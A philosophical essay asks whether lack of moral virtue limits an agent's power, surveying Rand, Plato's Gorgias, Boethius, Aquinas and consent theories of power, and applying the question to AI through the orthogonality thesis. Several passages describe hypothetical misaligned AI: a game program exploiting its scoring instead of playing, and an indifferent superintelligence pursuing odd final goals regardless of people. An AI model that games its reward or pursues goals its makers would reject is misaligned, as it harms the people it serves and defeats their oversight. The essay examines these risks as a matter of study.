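# Is evil impotent? Whether a lack of virtue limits an agent's power

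## What the claim says and how strong it is

The claim that evil is impotent takes its name from a sentence in *Atlas Shrugged*, Ayn Rand's 1957 novel. Its hero, John Galt, has led the country's scientists and industrialists out on strike. In a long speech late in the book, he says, "I saw that evil was impotent." He identifies evil with "the irrational, the blind, the anti-real", and says it wins only because good people are willing to serve it. The entry *Evil* in the Ayn Rand Lexicon quotes Galt's sentence alongside the line that evil "has no power but that which we let it extort from us". The Ayn Rand Institute, which promotes her philosophy, uses Galt's sentence in its course material, and in an April 2026 podcast the institute's Elan Journo and Onkar Ghate applied the idea to Soviet Russia and Iran.

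The claim is that a lack of moral virtue limits what a being can bring about or sustain, however clever or well armed it is. Plato argued for a version of it long before Rand, and the physicist David Deutsch has defended a modern one. The question is now practical because engineers are building AI systems that may have great abilities and no virtue.

Galt's sentence claims less than the slogan people take from it. He grants that evil can triumph, and denies only that it does so by its own strength. A dictator has an army, but other people raised it, fed it and agreed to march in it. Galt's claim is about where the power comes from, and a dangerous agent can still use power that others supply.

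### Two senses of power

The dispute over the claim is partly about what *power* means. In the ordinary sense, power is the capacity to bring about large effects in the world, whether or not they are good for anyone. Bertrand Russell's chapter *The Forms of Power* gives a similar definition, "the production of intended effects". Power in this sense comes in degrees. If two people have similar desires, and one achieves everything the other does and more, that person has more power. Russell also saw that some people's power can't be compared. If two artists both want to paint good pictures and get rich, and one succeeds only at the painting and the other only at getting rich, there is no way to work out which has more power.

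Russell's definition of power covers only "intended" effects, so it leaves out accidents. The broader definition, the capacity for large effects, includes them. It should, because an agent that does not care what it breaks may do most of its damage unintentionally.

The other sense comes from Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1925). Polus, an admirer of rhetoric, suggests to Socrates that orators have the chief power in their cities. Socrates says they do not, if Polus means "power in the sense of something good for him who has it". When Polus says he does, Socrates replies that orators and despots have the least power of anyone in the city, because they do whatever they think best but hardly ever what they wish. He accepts that despots kill, banish and confiscate as they see fit, but argues that this fails to get them what is truly good for them.

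A swindler who takes over a bank and wrecks his own life in the process has gained power in the ordinary sense but lost it in Plato's. Even a sound proof that the wicked are powerless in Plato's sense would not show that the bank's depositors are safe from him.

Rand's case for virtue conflates the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010) distinguishes her argument that virtue benefits a person, by bringing inner harmony and making them trustworthy, from her argument that virtue is part of real happiness, so that no gain could make up for the loss of integrity. The second argument, if it works, supports the claim only in Plato's sense. Unless marked otherwise, *power* means the capacity for large effects.

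### Virtue, and three ways of lacking it

The claim that evil is impotent concerns moral virtue, a settled disposition to care about others and treat them rightly. A shopkeeper who returns a banknote that a customer overpaid, when nobody would have found out, shows one moral virtue, honesty. Justice and kindness are others. Executive virtues are traits that help an agent carry out its aims, good or bad. A burglar who watches a house for three weeks before going near it has patience and self-control, and probably some courage. Both sides agree that a lazy, impulsive and cowardly villain will get little done. They disagree about whether a lack of moral virtue would limit the power of a villain who is hardworking, self-controlled and brave.

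Rand's use of "virtue" does not follow this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists her chief virtues as rationality, integrity, honesty, justice, independence, productiveness and pride. Kindness, charity and generosity are not among them. Productiveness seems to be an executive virtue, and so, at least in part, does rationality, which she describes as a commitment to full mental focus. If "evil" just means refusing to think, it is not very surprising that evil is weak. It is harder to say whether evil is weak when the word means not caring about other people, and that is the question that bears on AI.

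Moral virtue is also different from moral knowledge. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Leonard Dung describes the "amoralist" of philosophical debate, who might be a professor of ethics and give excellent moral advice but feel no motivation to follow it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) repeats an observation by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini that language models show consistently high moral understanding, which makes them less likely to exploit a badly worded instruction. This is encouraging evidence that such a system will understand what people mean, but whether it is virtuous depends on what it is disposed to do.

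A vicious agent is one that lacks moral virtue, whether from malice, selfishness or indifference. A malicious agent treats the suffering of others as a gain in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who spitefully steps on another person's gouty toes. A selfish agent harms people for its own benefit, like Rand's "looters", who seize by force or fraud what others have produced. An indifferent agent does not take other people into account. Rand mentions people who would not help a man or a dog lying mangled after a hit-and-run.

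An argument that vice weakens one kind of agent may not apply to another kind. A malicious agent puts effort into hurting people, which leaves less for its other aims. A selfish agent values its own life and comfort, so others can threaten or bribe it. An indifferent agent need not put any effort into cruelty, and it may care about its own survival only so far as survival serves some further aim.

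The AI systems that worry safety researchers are mostly indifferent rather than malicious. A misaligned AI pursues aims its makers and users did not intend and would reject. A harmless example, of a type Dung describes, is a game-playing program that exploits the scoring by going in circles to collect rewards instead of playing the game. The program does this because its training rewarded a high score, not out of ill will.

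The worry becomes serious when the stray aim is a *final goal*, something an agent wants for its own sake. Dung points out in a plain-language summary of his article that money is not a final goal for most people, because they want it for what it buys. An artificial agent's final goal could be much odder than anything humans want. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines an agent whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Such a machine would be vicious only in the sense that its plans take no account of people, but it could still harm them.

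### Three readings

The claim says that a vicious agent necessarily limits its own power, and "limits" can mean a great deal or very little.

On the absolute reading, no agent without moral virtue can achieve much. Rand comes close to this when she writes that the vicious achieve their goals only "for the range of a moment", and offers any criminal or any dictatorship as evidence. One clear case of a vicious agent with great and lasting effects would refute this reading. Critics think there have been several, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their objection that the Pharaohs, Stalin and Mao preserved both their lives and their power with terror, myth and bribery.

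On the comparative reading, a vicious agent achieves less than it would have achieved with virtue. This sets no upper limit on what the agent can achieve. A conqueror whose reach would have doubled with virtue is still a conqueror without it. The reading is also hard to test, partly because we can't observe how the same agent would have done with virtue. An agent that acquires virtue also acquires new goals, so the problem of Russell's two artists returns, since the agent may succeed at different things before and after it reforms.

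Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a formal version of the difficulty. He models an agent as moving through a tree of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. From any position *t* in the tree the agent can reach a set of lotteries, L(*t*), meaning the probability distributions over outcomes that its various strategies would produce. The position is worth as much to the agent as the best lottery in the set, measured by the agent's utility function *u*:

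$$u(t) = \max_{l \in \mathcal{L}(t)} u(l)$$

If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus some extra ones, it is at least as good for every possible goal, and it is natural to say that it gives the agent at least as much power. But often each position offers lotteries that the other lacks. Tarsney proves that no notion of power that is useful across goals in general can rank every pair of options, so some comparisons require knowing what the agent wants. He thinks the notion predicts more about agents with a good chance at absolute or near-absolute power.

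An honest trader and a cheat seem to be one of the unranked cases. The cheat can make profits that honesty rules out, while a trader with a reputation for honesty gets offers that no one makes to a known cheat. Anyone who says that honesty adds power has to specify what it adds power to do, or else measure power by the size of an agent's effects.

On the statistical reading, vicious agents tend to do worse over the long run. This is weaker than the original claim because it drops the word "necessarily", but much of what people say in the claim's favour supports only this reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records an objection to Rand that pushes her towards the same position. The objection is that human psychology and society vary too much to support more than "for the most part" generalisations about the rewards of virtue, and that a small injustice can lead to great rewards.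 A single successful tyrant does not refute the statistical reading, just as a smoker who reaches ninety does not refute the finding that smoking shortens lives on average. Testing it requires comparing groups of similar agents and deciding how long the long run is.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Vice might limit how much power an agent can gain without reducing most people's power, because most people would never get near the limit. Even if every agent would gain power by becoming virtuous, the vicious might still have more power on average if talented or well-placed agents were vicious more often. For AI, the combination to keep in view is a system that has far less power than it could have had with virtue, but still more than any human.

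### If nothing vicious is powerful, everything powerful is good

The absolute reading has an equivalent that looks quite different from it. "Nothing vicious is very powerful" and "whatever is very powerful is virtuous" exclude exactly the same thing, namely a very powerful agent without moral virtue. Write V(*x*) for "*x* is vicious" and P(*x*) for "*x* is very powerful":

$$V(x) \rightarrow \neg P(x) \quad \text{is equivalent to} \quad P(x) \rightarrow \neg V(x)$$

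"Virtuous" follows from "not vicious" because a vicious agent is by definition one that lacks moral virtue. If "vicious" meant only "malicious", it would follow only that very powerful agents are not malicious, and the sand-counting machine could still be very powerful.

People who argue that great intelligence brings goodness are therefore arguing for the absolute reading, usually without mentioning evil or impotence. Their argument also requires that nothing becomes very powerful without being very intelligent. This is doubtful for humans, since unintelligent people have inherited empires, but it is more plausible for an AI whose power would come from its intelligence.

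Their view conflicts with what Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. If he is right, the sand-counter could be a far better planner than any human and go on counting sand. The "almost" allows for exceptions. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, says the thesis is false if taken literally, since an agent that wants above all to be less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had it. He defends the thesis with such goals excluded. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible, not about whether all goals are equally likely or equally easy to build in.

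Orthogonality does not by itself refute the absolute reading. Someone might accept that a brilliant but vicious agent could exist and still think it would achieve nothing, perhaps because no one would work with it. Bostrom goes further and warns of systems that fail substantial moral or rational standards but are nevertheless "very powerful". Armstrong leaves less of a gap between intelligence and power, because he counts an agent as intelligent if it can effectively achieve its goals in general situations. If intelligence in this sense excluded some goal, no efficient agent with that goal could exist, even if a whole society spent a million years trying to design one.

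Even so, Armstrong finds the argument that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally "surprisingly common". One version he cites goes back to the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who held that every agent must, as an agent, respect the freedom and well-being of all others. In *Intelligence Entails Ethics*, Morari argues from power that a system able to reshape the world would need a cognitive structure that contradicts the orthogonality thesis. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) holds that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That would give an intelligent creature some values, but not necessarily moral virtue, since even a tapeworm has values in this sense. Dung reports the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that moral learning and other learning depend on each other, so highly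 intelligent systems would by default be responsive to moral considerations. "By default" allows exceptions, so this supports the statistical reading at most. Dung replies that an agent can know what it ought to do and not want to do it.

The traditional arguments that evil is impotent rest on different grounds. Plato denied that the wicked have any real power, as did later Christian thinkers who held the privation theory, on which evil is a lack of good and has no being of its own. Rand held that evil lives off what good people make and do. The consent theory of power similarly holds that rulers have only the power that other people's obedience gives them. Others have argued that wrongdoers cannot trust one another enough to do anything large together. Aristotle held that practical wisdom, the ability to reason well about how to live and act, requires moral virtue, which implies that vice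 damages judgement. The opposing view is that power is neutral between good and bad agents, or even favours the unscrupulous.

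## The view that the wicked have no real power

In the *Gorgias*, Socrates tells Polus that tyrants have the least power in their cities. Polus, a young pupil of the rhetoric teacher Gorgias, envies tyrants because they can kill, banish or rob anyone they please, and he thinks a skilled orator can do the same.

### Socrates' argument against Polus

The argument runs from 466a to 468e in the standard numbering of Plato's text. In Benjamin Jowett's translation, on the Internet Classics Archive, Polus agrees to each step, though towards the end Socrates has to press him for answers. It goes roughly as follows:

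1. Power is a good to the person who has it.
2. When people do one thing for the sake of another, what they want is the second thing. A patient who drinks unpleasant medicine wants health, and a merchant who risks a sea voyage wants wealth.
3. Killing, banishing and confiscating are in themselves neither good nor bad. People do them because they expect to be better off.
4. So a person wants to do these things only if they really are good for him.
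5. A tyrant who kills someone in the mistaken belief that it is good for him does what seems best to him, but he does not do what he wants.
6. Since great power is a good, a tyrant who acts like this does not have great power.

The distinction between doing what seems best and doing what one wants is less strange than Polus thinks. Someone who drinks poison from a bottle wrongly labelled as medicine does what seems best to him, but not what he wants, which is to get well. In *Plato and Aristotle on Moral Ignorance and Corruption of Character*, Nielsen (2023) compares this to the way people say "you don't want to eat that" to someone who is about to eat it.

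The argument depends on its first premise more than it seems to. Brown and Shaw, in *Socrates and Coherent Desire* (2024), find four claims in Polus's position that cannot all be true. He thinks that power is the ability to do what one wants, and that doing what one wants is the same as doing what one thinks best. He admits that doing what one thinks best without intelligence is bad for the person who does it, but he also thinks that power is good for whoever has it. Socrates wants him to stop equating what one wants with what one thinks best. Polus could just as well give up the claim that power is good for whoever has it, and say that a fool's power is real and will ruin him. The ordinary sense of *power* already allows for power that is bad for the person who has it.

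Socrates uses an example to block this reply from Polus. He imagines walking into a crowded marketplace with a dagger under his arm and announcing that he has become a tyrant, because he can kill anyone he chooses. Anybody could have great power in that way, he says, and could also burn the dockyards and warships of Athens. Polus says that this is not great power, because the man would certainly be punished. Socrates takes Polus to be admitting that power has to benefit its owner.

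But the man with the dagger may instead have little power because the crowd will seize him after the first or second stabbing, whereas a tyrant with a bodyguard can go on killing for years. Punishment reduces the man's power by stopping him, whether or not it also makes him worse off. If he burned the fleet, Athens would have lost it even if the city executed him the next morning.

The premise about means and ends is sounder, once Socrates has corrected it. At first he seems to suggest that people never want what they do, only what they get by it. As Brown and Shaw point out, he quickly restricts the claim to things done *for the sake of* something else, which leaves room for acts that people want for their own sake. A malicious tyrant may want his enemy's death in this way. Nielsen replies on Socrates' behalf that people who choose an act for its own sake still choose it as something good.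 That may be true, but then the argument depends on whether people want what they take to be good or what really is good.

Also, some agents probably do not aim at their own good. A man who blows himself up for a cause may not care whether doing so is good for him, and Bostrom's sand-counting machine would not care either. Proving that their actions were bad for them would not show that they had failed to get what they wanted.

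### Whether tyrants really harm themselves

Even if every premise is granted, Socrates' conclusion is weaker than his first claim to Polus. He concludes that a man *may* do what seems good to him without having great power. Brown and Shaw accept that the argument does not show that tyrants actually fail to get what they want. To show that, Socrates needs a further premise, that injustice is always bad for the person who commits it.

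Polus attacks this premise with the case of Archelaus, then king of Macedonia. He was the son of a slave woman and had no right to the throne. Polus says Archelaus invited his uncle and his cousin to dinner, got them drunk, drove them off in a wagon by night and murdered them. He then drowned his seven-year-old half-brother, the lawful heir, in a well, and told the boy's mother that her son had fallen in while chasing a goose. He shows no remorse. Polus suggests sarcastically that he must be the most miserable man in Macedonia. Socrates agrees that if Archelaus is wicked, he is miserable.

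His reason, as Nielsen explains it, is that injustice is to the soul what disease is to the body. A person lives and makes decisions with his soul, so damage to it spoils everything else he has. But she also asks whether the gains from injustice might be worth the damage. Someone who commits the perfect crime corrupts himself to some extent but also becomes very rich. Socrates first gets Polus to agree that injustice is more shameful than poverty or illness, and then that it is worse. Nielsen thinks this works because Polus was decently brought up, and that a young man with no sense of shame would not give in so easily.

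Brown and Shaw offer a different account of how tyrants fail. They think Socrates counts only unconditional goods as truly good. Wealth does not qualify, because a fool can harm himself with it, so a tyrant who has seized a fortune may not yet have anything he wants. This would make failure very common. It also makes it harder to believe that the tyrant wants what the account says he wants, since he would say that he wanted the fortune. Brown and Shaw acknowledge this difficulty.

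In the *Republic*, Plato comes closer to describing a loss of power in the ordinary sense. The tyrant, in Nielsen's account, lives in fear, stays mostly indoors and cannot travel abroad as other citizens do. He has to flatter the worst people, and his appetites grow faster than he can satisfy them. These are real restrictions, but a ruler who never leaves his palace can still send out soldiers. And if nothing satisfies him, he will probably take more from his subjects.

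### Can "what one wants" mean "what is good for one"?

Scholars disagree about what Socrates means when he says that everyone wants the good. Wolfsdorf (2008), in *Gorgias 466a4–468e5*, reports that for much of the twentieth century most scholars took him to mean that everyone has a true self, which desires what is really good even when the everyday self wants something else. On this reading, a tyrant frustrates his true self's desire whenever he murders someone.

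Terry Penner reached a similar conclusion in 1991 without appealing to a true self. He argued that parents want what is best for their children, and that only a very obtuse parent would think this must be whatever the parent believes is best. In his view, people want what is best for themselves in the same way. Wolfsdorf illustrates what this implies with John, who wants to marry an heiress and wrongly believes that Mary is one. Most people would say that John wants to marry Mary, but on Penner's view he does not, because marrying her will not bring him the happiness he really wants. Even if Penner is right about what John wants, John is still married to Mary after the wedding. Similarly, a tyrant who did not "want" to banish a citizen has still banished him.

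Heda Segvic compares Socratic wanting to perception. A person perceives a tree only if their image of it comes from the tree in the right way. Similarly, she says, a person wants something in Socrates' sense only if the wanting comes from recognising that the thing is good. She thinks people do not already use this notion, though they occasionally grope for and need it. If so, Socrates has not contradicted Polus, who was using "want" in its ordinary sense.

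Chafets, in a University of Chicago dissertation, holds that each desire we act on is for its object *provided that* the object is good. Similarly, a customer might ask a fishmonger for mackerel provided that it is fresh. If he goes home with stale mackerel, he has not got what he asked for, even if he never notices. This account fits many desires, but it is less clear that a man like Archelaus wants the throne on this condition. He might want it even if a philosopher convinced him that it would make him a worse man.

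Other scholars think Socrates does not believe the premise. Kevin McTighe argued in 1984 that Socrates aims to shake Polus's confidence in his own wisdom. Roslyn Weiss thinks that Socrates is getting Polus to give up a nasty opinion about killing and confiscation, and that the second half of the argument is invalid. Wolfsdorf takes a middle position. He thinks Socrates borrows a premise that ordinary people would accept so that he can more quickly reach a claim he does believe, that orators do not know how to bring about the good they aim at.

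Brown and Shaw make the best attempt to defend the argument as sincere. The argument requires that what the tyrant wants be both what he wants from his own point of view and what is really good. Many readers accuse Socrates of sliding from one requirement to the other. Brown and Shaw reply that by wanting, Socrates means having a desire that emerges on reflection. They compare this with his telling Polus that Polus believes something he has just denied, because it follows from his deeper beliefs. A tyrant might likewise discover under questioning that his deeper commitments conflict with his crimes.

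Perhaps many would, but this is a prediction about how the questioning would go, and a tyrant with consistent aims and no concern for justice would be an exception. A deeper want also doesn't cancel a more immediate one. Nielsen is surely right that people prefer what is good to what only seems good. But a tyrant who wants a good life in this sense can also want his rival dead, and he may get only his rival's death.

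### Boethius's argument from prison

About nine centuries later, the Roman aristocrat Boethius took up the argument in *The Consolation of Philosophy*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anicius Manlius Severinus Boethius*, he became one of the most senior officials of Theoderic, the Ostrogothic king who ruled Italy, and quickly made enemies at court, probably by attacking corruption. They accused him of treason and magic, and he wrote the book in prison before his execution, probably in 526. In it, a prisoner named Boethius complains to a lady, Philosophy, that the wicked flourish and trample on the good. She answers that the good are always strong and the bad always weak.

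In the second chapter of Book IV, which H. R. James translates in the edition at Project Gutenberg, she argues like this:

1. Every accomplishment requires both will and power, so a person who wants an end and fails to reach it lacks the power to reach it.
2. All people, good and bad, want happiness.
3. Happiness is the same thing as the good.
4. People who attain the good become good.
5. The wicked have not become good, so they have not attained it.
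6. So the wicked lack the power to get what they want, and the good have it.

The first premise is reasonable, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Philosophy needs. She says that a man is strong in what he can accomplish and weak in what he cannot. By that rule, a king who cannot make himself happy but can have his minister killed is weak in one respect and strong in another. She calls the wicked "wholly destitute of strength" because they fail to get the one thing she thinks matters.

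She argued for the third premise in Book III. In W. V. Cooper's translation of *The Consolation of Philosophy*, she says that a man who rides for his health wants the health more than the riding. She then argues that people seek everything else for the sake of the good and also for the sake of happiness, so the good and happiness must be the same. This follows only if everyone has a single ultimate aim.

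The fourth premise is the weakest, because "good" can mean beneficial or morally good. Getting something beneficial, such as a house, does not make anyone a better person. If the good that everyone seeks includes moral virtue, attaining it does make people good, but then the argument proves only that people without virtue have failed to get it. The argument also depends on the assumption that the wicked were trying to get virtue.

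Philosophy compares the wicked to a man who cannot use his feet and tries to walk on his hands. He is obviously weaker than a man who walks on his feet, and she thinks the wicked are weak in the same way, because they pursue happiness through their appetites instead of through the virtues. The comparison suggests that vice is a clumsy way to pursue happiness, but it does not show that the wicked never reach it, since a man can still cross a room on his hands.

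She then raises the obvious objection herself, that the wicked do have an ability, namely to do evil. The Latin word she uses for it is *possibilitas*. According to the *Commentary Cons. Phil. Book 4 Prosa 2*, it is deliberately ironic, since it does not mean quite the same as the usual words for power. She has three replies:

- Evil is nothing, so people who can do only evil can do nothing. This depends on the privation theory. Her proof in Book III was that God can do everything and cannot do evil, and the prisoner asked whether she was playing with him.
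- God is omnipotent and can do only good, while human beings can also do evil and are not omnipotent. So those who can do evil have less power. But good people are human too, and this gives them no advantage over wicked people. It shows at most that the greatest possible power need not include an ability to do evil.
- All power is desirable, and the ability to commit crimes is not desirable, so it is not power. This is Polus's first premise again, and anyone who rejected it there can reject it here.

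Two chapters later the prisoner says he still wishes that the wicked were not free to destroy good people. Philosophy replies that the wicked are worse off when they succeed. It is wretched to want to do evil, she says, and more wretched to have been able to do it, because "without the power the wretched will would fail of effect". Here she uses *power* in the same sense as Polus. When the prisoner hopes that the wicked will soon lose this power, she assures him that they will, since life is short, but death also ends the power of good rulers.

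### What the tyrant's victims gain

If both arguments succeed, they show that Archelaus is miserable, because he lacks what is good for him and so lacks what he most deeply wants. But he still managed to kill his uncle, his cousin and his half-brother, and the conclusion about his welfare would be just as true if he had killed a thousand times as many people. Socrates tells Polus that a man who seizes a tyranny and escapes punishment is more miserable than one who is caught and tortured to death in the attempt, so on this view the worst-off tyrant might well be the one whom nobody can stop.

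The argument could still protect people indirectly, because a tyrant who believed it would have a selfish reason to stop. But he would have to care about his own good and be open to persuasion, and Plato acknowledges that not everyone is. When Polus concedes, the older and tougher Callicles takes his place and tells Socrates that restraint is for people too weak to get what they want.

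## The view that evil lives off the good

Plato and Boethius asked whether a tyrant's strength does him any good. Other writers have asked where it comes from, and have answered that it comes from something good or from other people. Augustine and Aquinas traced it to the health, courage and intelligence that God gave the tyrant. Rand traced it to the people he robs, and the consent theorists to the people who obey him. The difference matters because a tyrant's followers can desert him, but he would still have his intelligence.

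### Evil as a lack of good

As a young man, Augustine, later a bishop in Roman North Africa, belonged to the Manichaeans, a sect that believed in an evil power as real as God. He gave this up for the privation theory, on which everything that exists is good so far as it exists, and evil is the loss of some good, as illness is the loss of health. When a patient recovers, the illness stops existing rather than moving somewhere else. In the *Confessions* he adds that anything that lost all its goodness would stop existing too.

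This can sound like a play on words. Existing and being good seem to be different things, as the introduction to the anthology chapter *Augustine on Evil as the Privation of Goodness* points out. Thomas Aquinas addressed the problem in the thirteenth century, in the part of his *Summa Theologiae* called *The Distinction between Good and Evil*. He says that the good is whatever is desirable, and that everything desires its own existence and completion. "Good" here covers much more than moral goodness. A wolf's teeth are good in this sense, even though they harm sheep.

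Aquinas holds that evil is the lack of something a thing ought to have, as blindness is the lack of sight in an animal that should see. Being slower than a deer or weaker than a lion does not make a man evil, because a man is not supposed to have that speed or strength. Evil therefore always needs something good to exist in, just as blindness needs an animal.

Aquinas then considers the objection that evil must exist, because it corrupts good things and what does not exist cannot act. He replies that "acting" can mean different things. Whiteness makes a wall white just by being its colour, while a painter makes it white by doing something to it. Evil in itself corrupts a thing only in the way whiteness whitens a wall, because it *is* the corruption. It can act as the painter does only through some good joined to it, since "every action begins from some form", meaning some real feature of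 the agent. People also don't aim at evil as such. The glutton is after pleasure, not unreasonableness.

This is the important step for the claim that evil is impotent. A strangler uses strong hands and a clear head, which are both goods. His evil is a lack of justice, which does not make his grip any stronger.

Aristotle seems to go further when he remarks that complete evil would destroy itself. Aquinas used this remark to argue that there is no supreme evil power. As the Catholic Treasury Network summarises the argument, such a power would have to destroy all good, and with it all being, including its own. Aristotle's point, in *Nicomachean Ethics* IV.5, is more modest, because he is discussing bad temper. People can get angry with the wrong people, about the wrong things, too much, too quickly or for too long. He says nobody has all these faults together, because evil destroys even itself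 and becomes unbearable when complete. A man who raged at everyone about everything and never calmed down would probably not last long. But a man can be dangerous with only a few of these faults, and he can stay calm while he plans.

### Rand's argument from production

Rand was an atheist, but Galt's speech contains a sentence that Augustine could almost have written. Evil is "an absence and a negation", Galt says in a passage that the Ayn Rand Institute reprints. Her argument for its impotence is about economics more than metaphysics, and goes roughly like this:

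1. A living thing stays alive only by acting to get what it needs.
2. Human beings have to produce most of what they need. In a drought animals die, while people dig irrigation canals.
3. Production depends on reason. Nobody can dig a ditch or build a cyclotron without knowing what he is trying to do and how to do it.
4. People can choose whether to think, and evil is at bottom the refusal to think.
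5. So evil people, as far as they are evil, cannot produce what keeps them alive, and must live on what rational people produce.
6. So they hold power only while rational people go on supporting them.

*No Tributes to Caesar*, an essay in the Ayn Rand Institute's journal *New Ideal*, states the conclusion that evil cannot sustain life and lasts only through support from the good. *Atlas Shrugged* illustrates this in a scene near the end. The government has captured Galt and is torturing him with an electrical machine to make him run the economy. The machine breaks down, none of his captors knows how to fix it, and Galt tells them.

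The first three steps are mostly right. The argument depends on the fourth, which relies on Rand's own definition of evil. Many torturers have known how to repair their equipment. A person can think very carefully about how to get a neighbour's farm and not at all about whether he should have it. Rand would say that he is evading something, which is a criticism of his judgement, but he can still plan.

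### The sanction of the victim

In Rand's view, looters need "the sanction of the victim" as well as his goods. By this she means the victim's moral approval, or at least his agreement to behave as if he were in the wrong. New Ideal's *Discovering Atlantis* follows Hank Rearden, a steelmaker in *Atlas Shrugged*, as he gradually works this out.

A government official comes to make Rearden sell the alloy to a state laboratory. Rearden says he is listening only because of the threat of arrest, and dares the man to send soldiers and take the metal openly. The official is horrified and asks what the public would think. Later a bureaucrat, Floyd Ferris, tries to blackmail him over an illegal sale. Ferris admits that the government makes such laws so that people will break them and it can profit from their guilt. Rearden sees that his trial will work only if he plays the part of a criminal. His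 wife tries something similar at home. She has found out about his affair and wants him to feel worthless whenever he takes pride in his work, but he will feel that way only if he accepts her standards.

The Atlas Society's *The Sanction of the Victim* (2014) quotes Galt's line about the enemy: "My sanction was its only power". In passages collected by the Ayn Rand Institute, Rand says that people sanction evil even by discussing it in a neutral tone, or by keeping silent when others could take the silence for agreement. In her last public lecture, *The Sanction of the Victims*, she applied the idea to American businessmen who gave money to universities where professors attacked capitalism. She called it a "moral crime" to support "your own destroyers".

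This view is partly right. Governments that rob people usually call it something else, which they probably wouldn't bother to do if it made no difference. A victim who feels guilty is also easier to rob than one who has to be watched. But Rearden says that the official has guns, jails and laws, that he could have seized the mills, and that nobody would have come to defend them. If so, the robbery could go ahead without Rearden's sanction, though his sanction makes it easier and more respectable.

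Rand did not expect anyone to copy the strike. *Discovering Atlantis* reports that she called it an element of "fantasy" in her early notes. The essay explains that one man could not organise it in reality because there are too many productive people, and most of them are mixed cases. Its examples include Bill Gates, who built a fortune honestly but also argued for welfare policies, and the founders of Google, who created a great search engine but also cooperated with Chinese censors. This concession is sensible, but it weakens the sixth step in practice, because evil may keep the producers' support indefinitely if they can't all withdraw it.

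### Soviet Russia and Iran

The Soviet Union is an awkward case for Rand, who grew up there and thought its system thoroughly evil. In the Ayn Rand Institute's April 2026 discussion, Journo and Ghate contrast her view with the standard view of evil and take up what they call the "paradox of Soviet danger" and the "illusion of Soviet technology". On Rand's premises, the paradox is that a state that suppressed independent thought should not have been able to threaten anyone, yet the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads.

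A follower of Rand can answer that much Soviet technology came from freer countries. American firms helped design Soviet factories around 1930, and spies brought Moscow the design of the first American plutonium bomb. But borrowing doesn't explain everything the Soviet Union achieved. It launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, six days before *Atlas Shrugged* came out. Also, a bomb built from a stolen design does as much damage as one built from an original design.

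The discussion of Iran covers how observers overstate the regime's power, the failures of American foreign policy, and altruism as something that empowers evil. The reading list includes a book by Journo whose subtitle calls America's response to Islamic totalitarianism "self-crippled". The idea seems to be that a hostile regime looks strong when a stronger country holds back for bad moral reasons. That may be true of some regimes at some times, but it is a comparison between two governments. A government that could not stand up to the United States may still be able to imprison or kill its own citizens.

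### Power by consent

The consent theory of power makes a similar claim without Rand's view of economics. Its classic statement is the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, which the French writer Étienne de La Boétie wrote around 1550. He wonders why so many towns and nations put up with one man, who is often the feeblest among them. La Boétie argues that a tyrant has only two eyes, so he can spy on people only with their help. If they stop supporting him, he will fall without a fight, like a huge statue that has lost its base.

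Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, turned this into a theory of resistance in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He says a ruler's power depends on authority, people to serve him, their skills, habits of obedience, property and money, and the ability to punish. A ruler gets all of these from other people. Even the ability to punish depends on guards doing their jobs. Sharp therefore argues that people who want to bring down a ruler should work out which of these they supply and stop supplying it, through strikes, boycotts, refusing to pay taxes or any of the other 198 methods he lists.

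La Boétie and Sharp think a ruler depends on helpers, but unlike Rand, they don't think the helpers have to be good. La Boétie thinks a tyrant's closest helpers are usually as bad as he is. Five or six men have his ear and share in his plunder. They have six hundred under them who profit in the same way, and those have six thousand, so a great many people have something to lose if the tyrant goes.

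The consent theory applies to rulers in general, since a just king depends on his tax collectors as much as Archelaus did. It leads to the impotence claim only if we add that people are less willing to help the vicious. They often are, but a vicious person can overcome their reluctance by paying them well or frightening them. This tendency supports the statistical reading, that the vicious do worse on average.

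Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who had fled Nazi Germany, distinguished power from violence more sharply in *On Violence* (1970). She uses *power* to mean people's ability to act together, which belongs to a group and lasts only as long as the group does. Violence depends on weapons and other tools, and a few people can use it against many. She says that the extreme form of power is all against one, while the extreme form of violence is one against all. She writes that violence can destroy power but is "utterly incapable of creating it", so a gunman can get instant obedience but not power in her sense.

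Her distinction explains why regimes often turn most violent when they are losing support. It gives less support to the claim that evil is weak. What she calls violence gives people plenty of power in the ordinary sense, and on her account it can destroy what a whole community has built. She also doesn't tie power to virtue. A united majority that drives out a minority has a great deal of power in her sense, because this is very nearly a case of all against one.

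### Strength without justice

Privation theorists are right, on their own terms, that a murderer acts through his good qualities, but he may have a great many of them. Aquinas comes close to saying so when he asks whether evil could destroy all the good in a thing. He says that blindness completely destroys sight, but the thing that is blind loses none of its substance, just as darkness takes nothing from the air. Evil does reduce a thing's readiness for the good it lacks, he says, because sins come between the soul and God's grace like objects placed between the air and the sun.

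On this view, the strangler has lost his justice, and every crime makes him less ready to regain it, but he keeps his hands and his brain. The fallen angels are a much worse case. Elsewhere in the *Summa*, Aquinas holds that they kept all of their natural knowledge when they lost their goodness. On this account, the devil is far cleverer than any human being, even though evil is a lack of good.

The theory suggests that the most harmful agents will be those who lack justice but have the most good in them otherwise. A stupid, sickly tyrant has more privations than a brilliant, healthy one, but he will probably do less damage.

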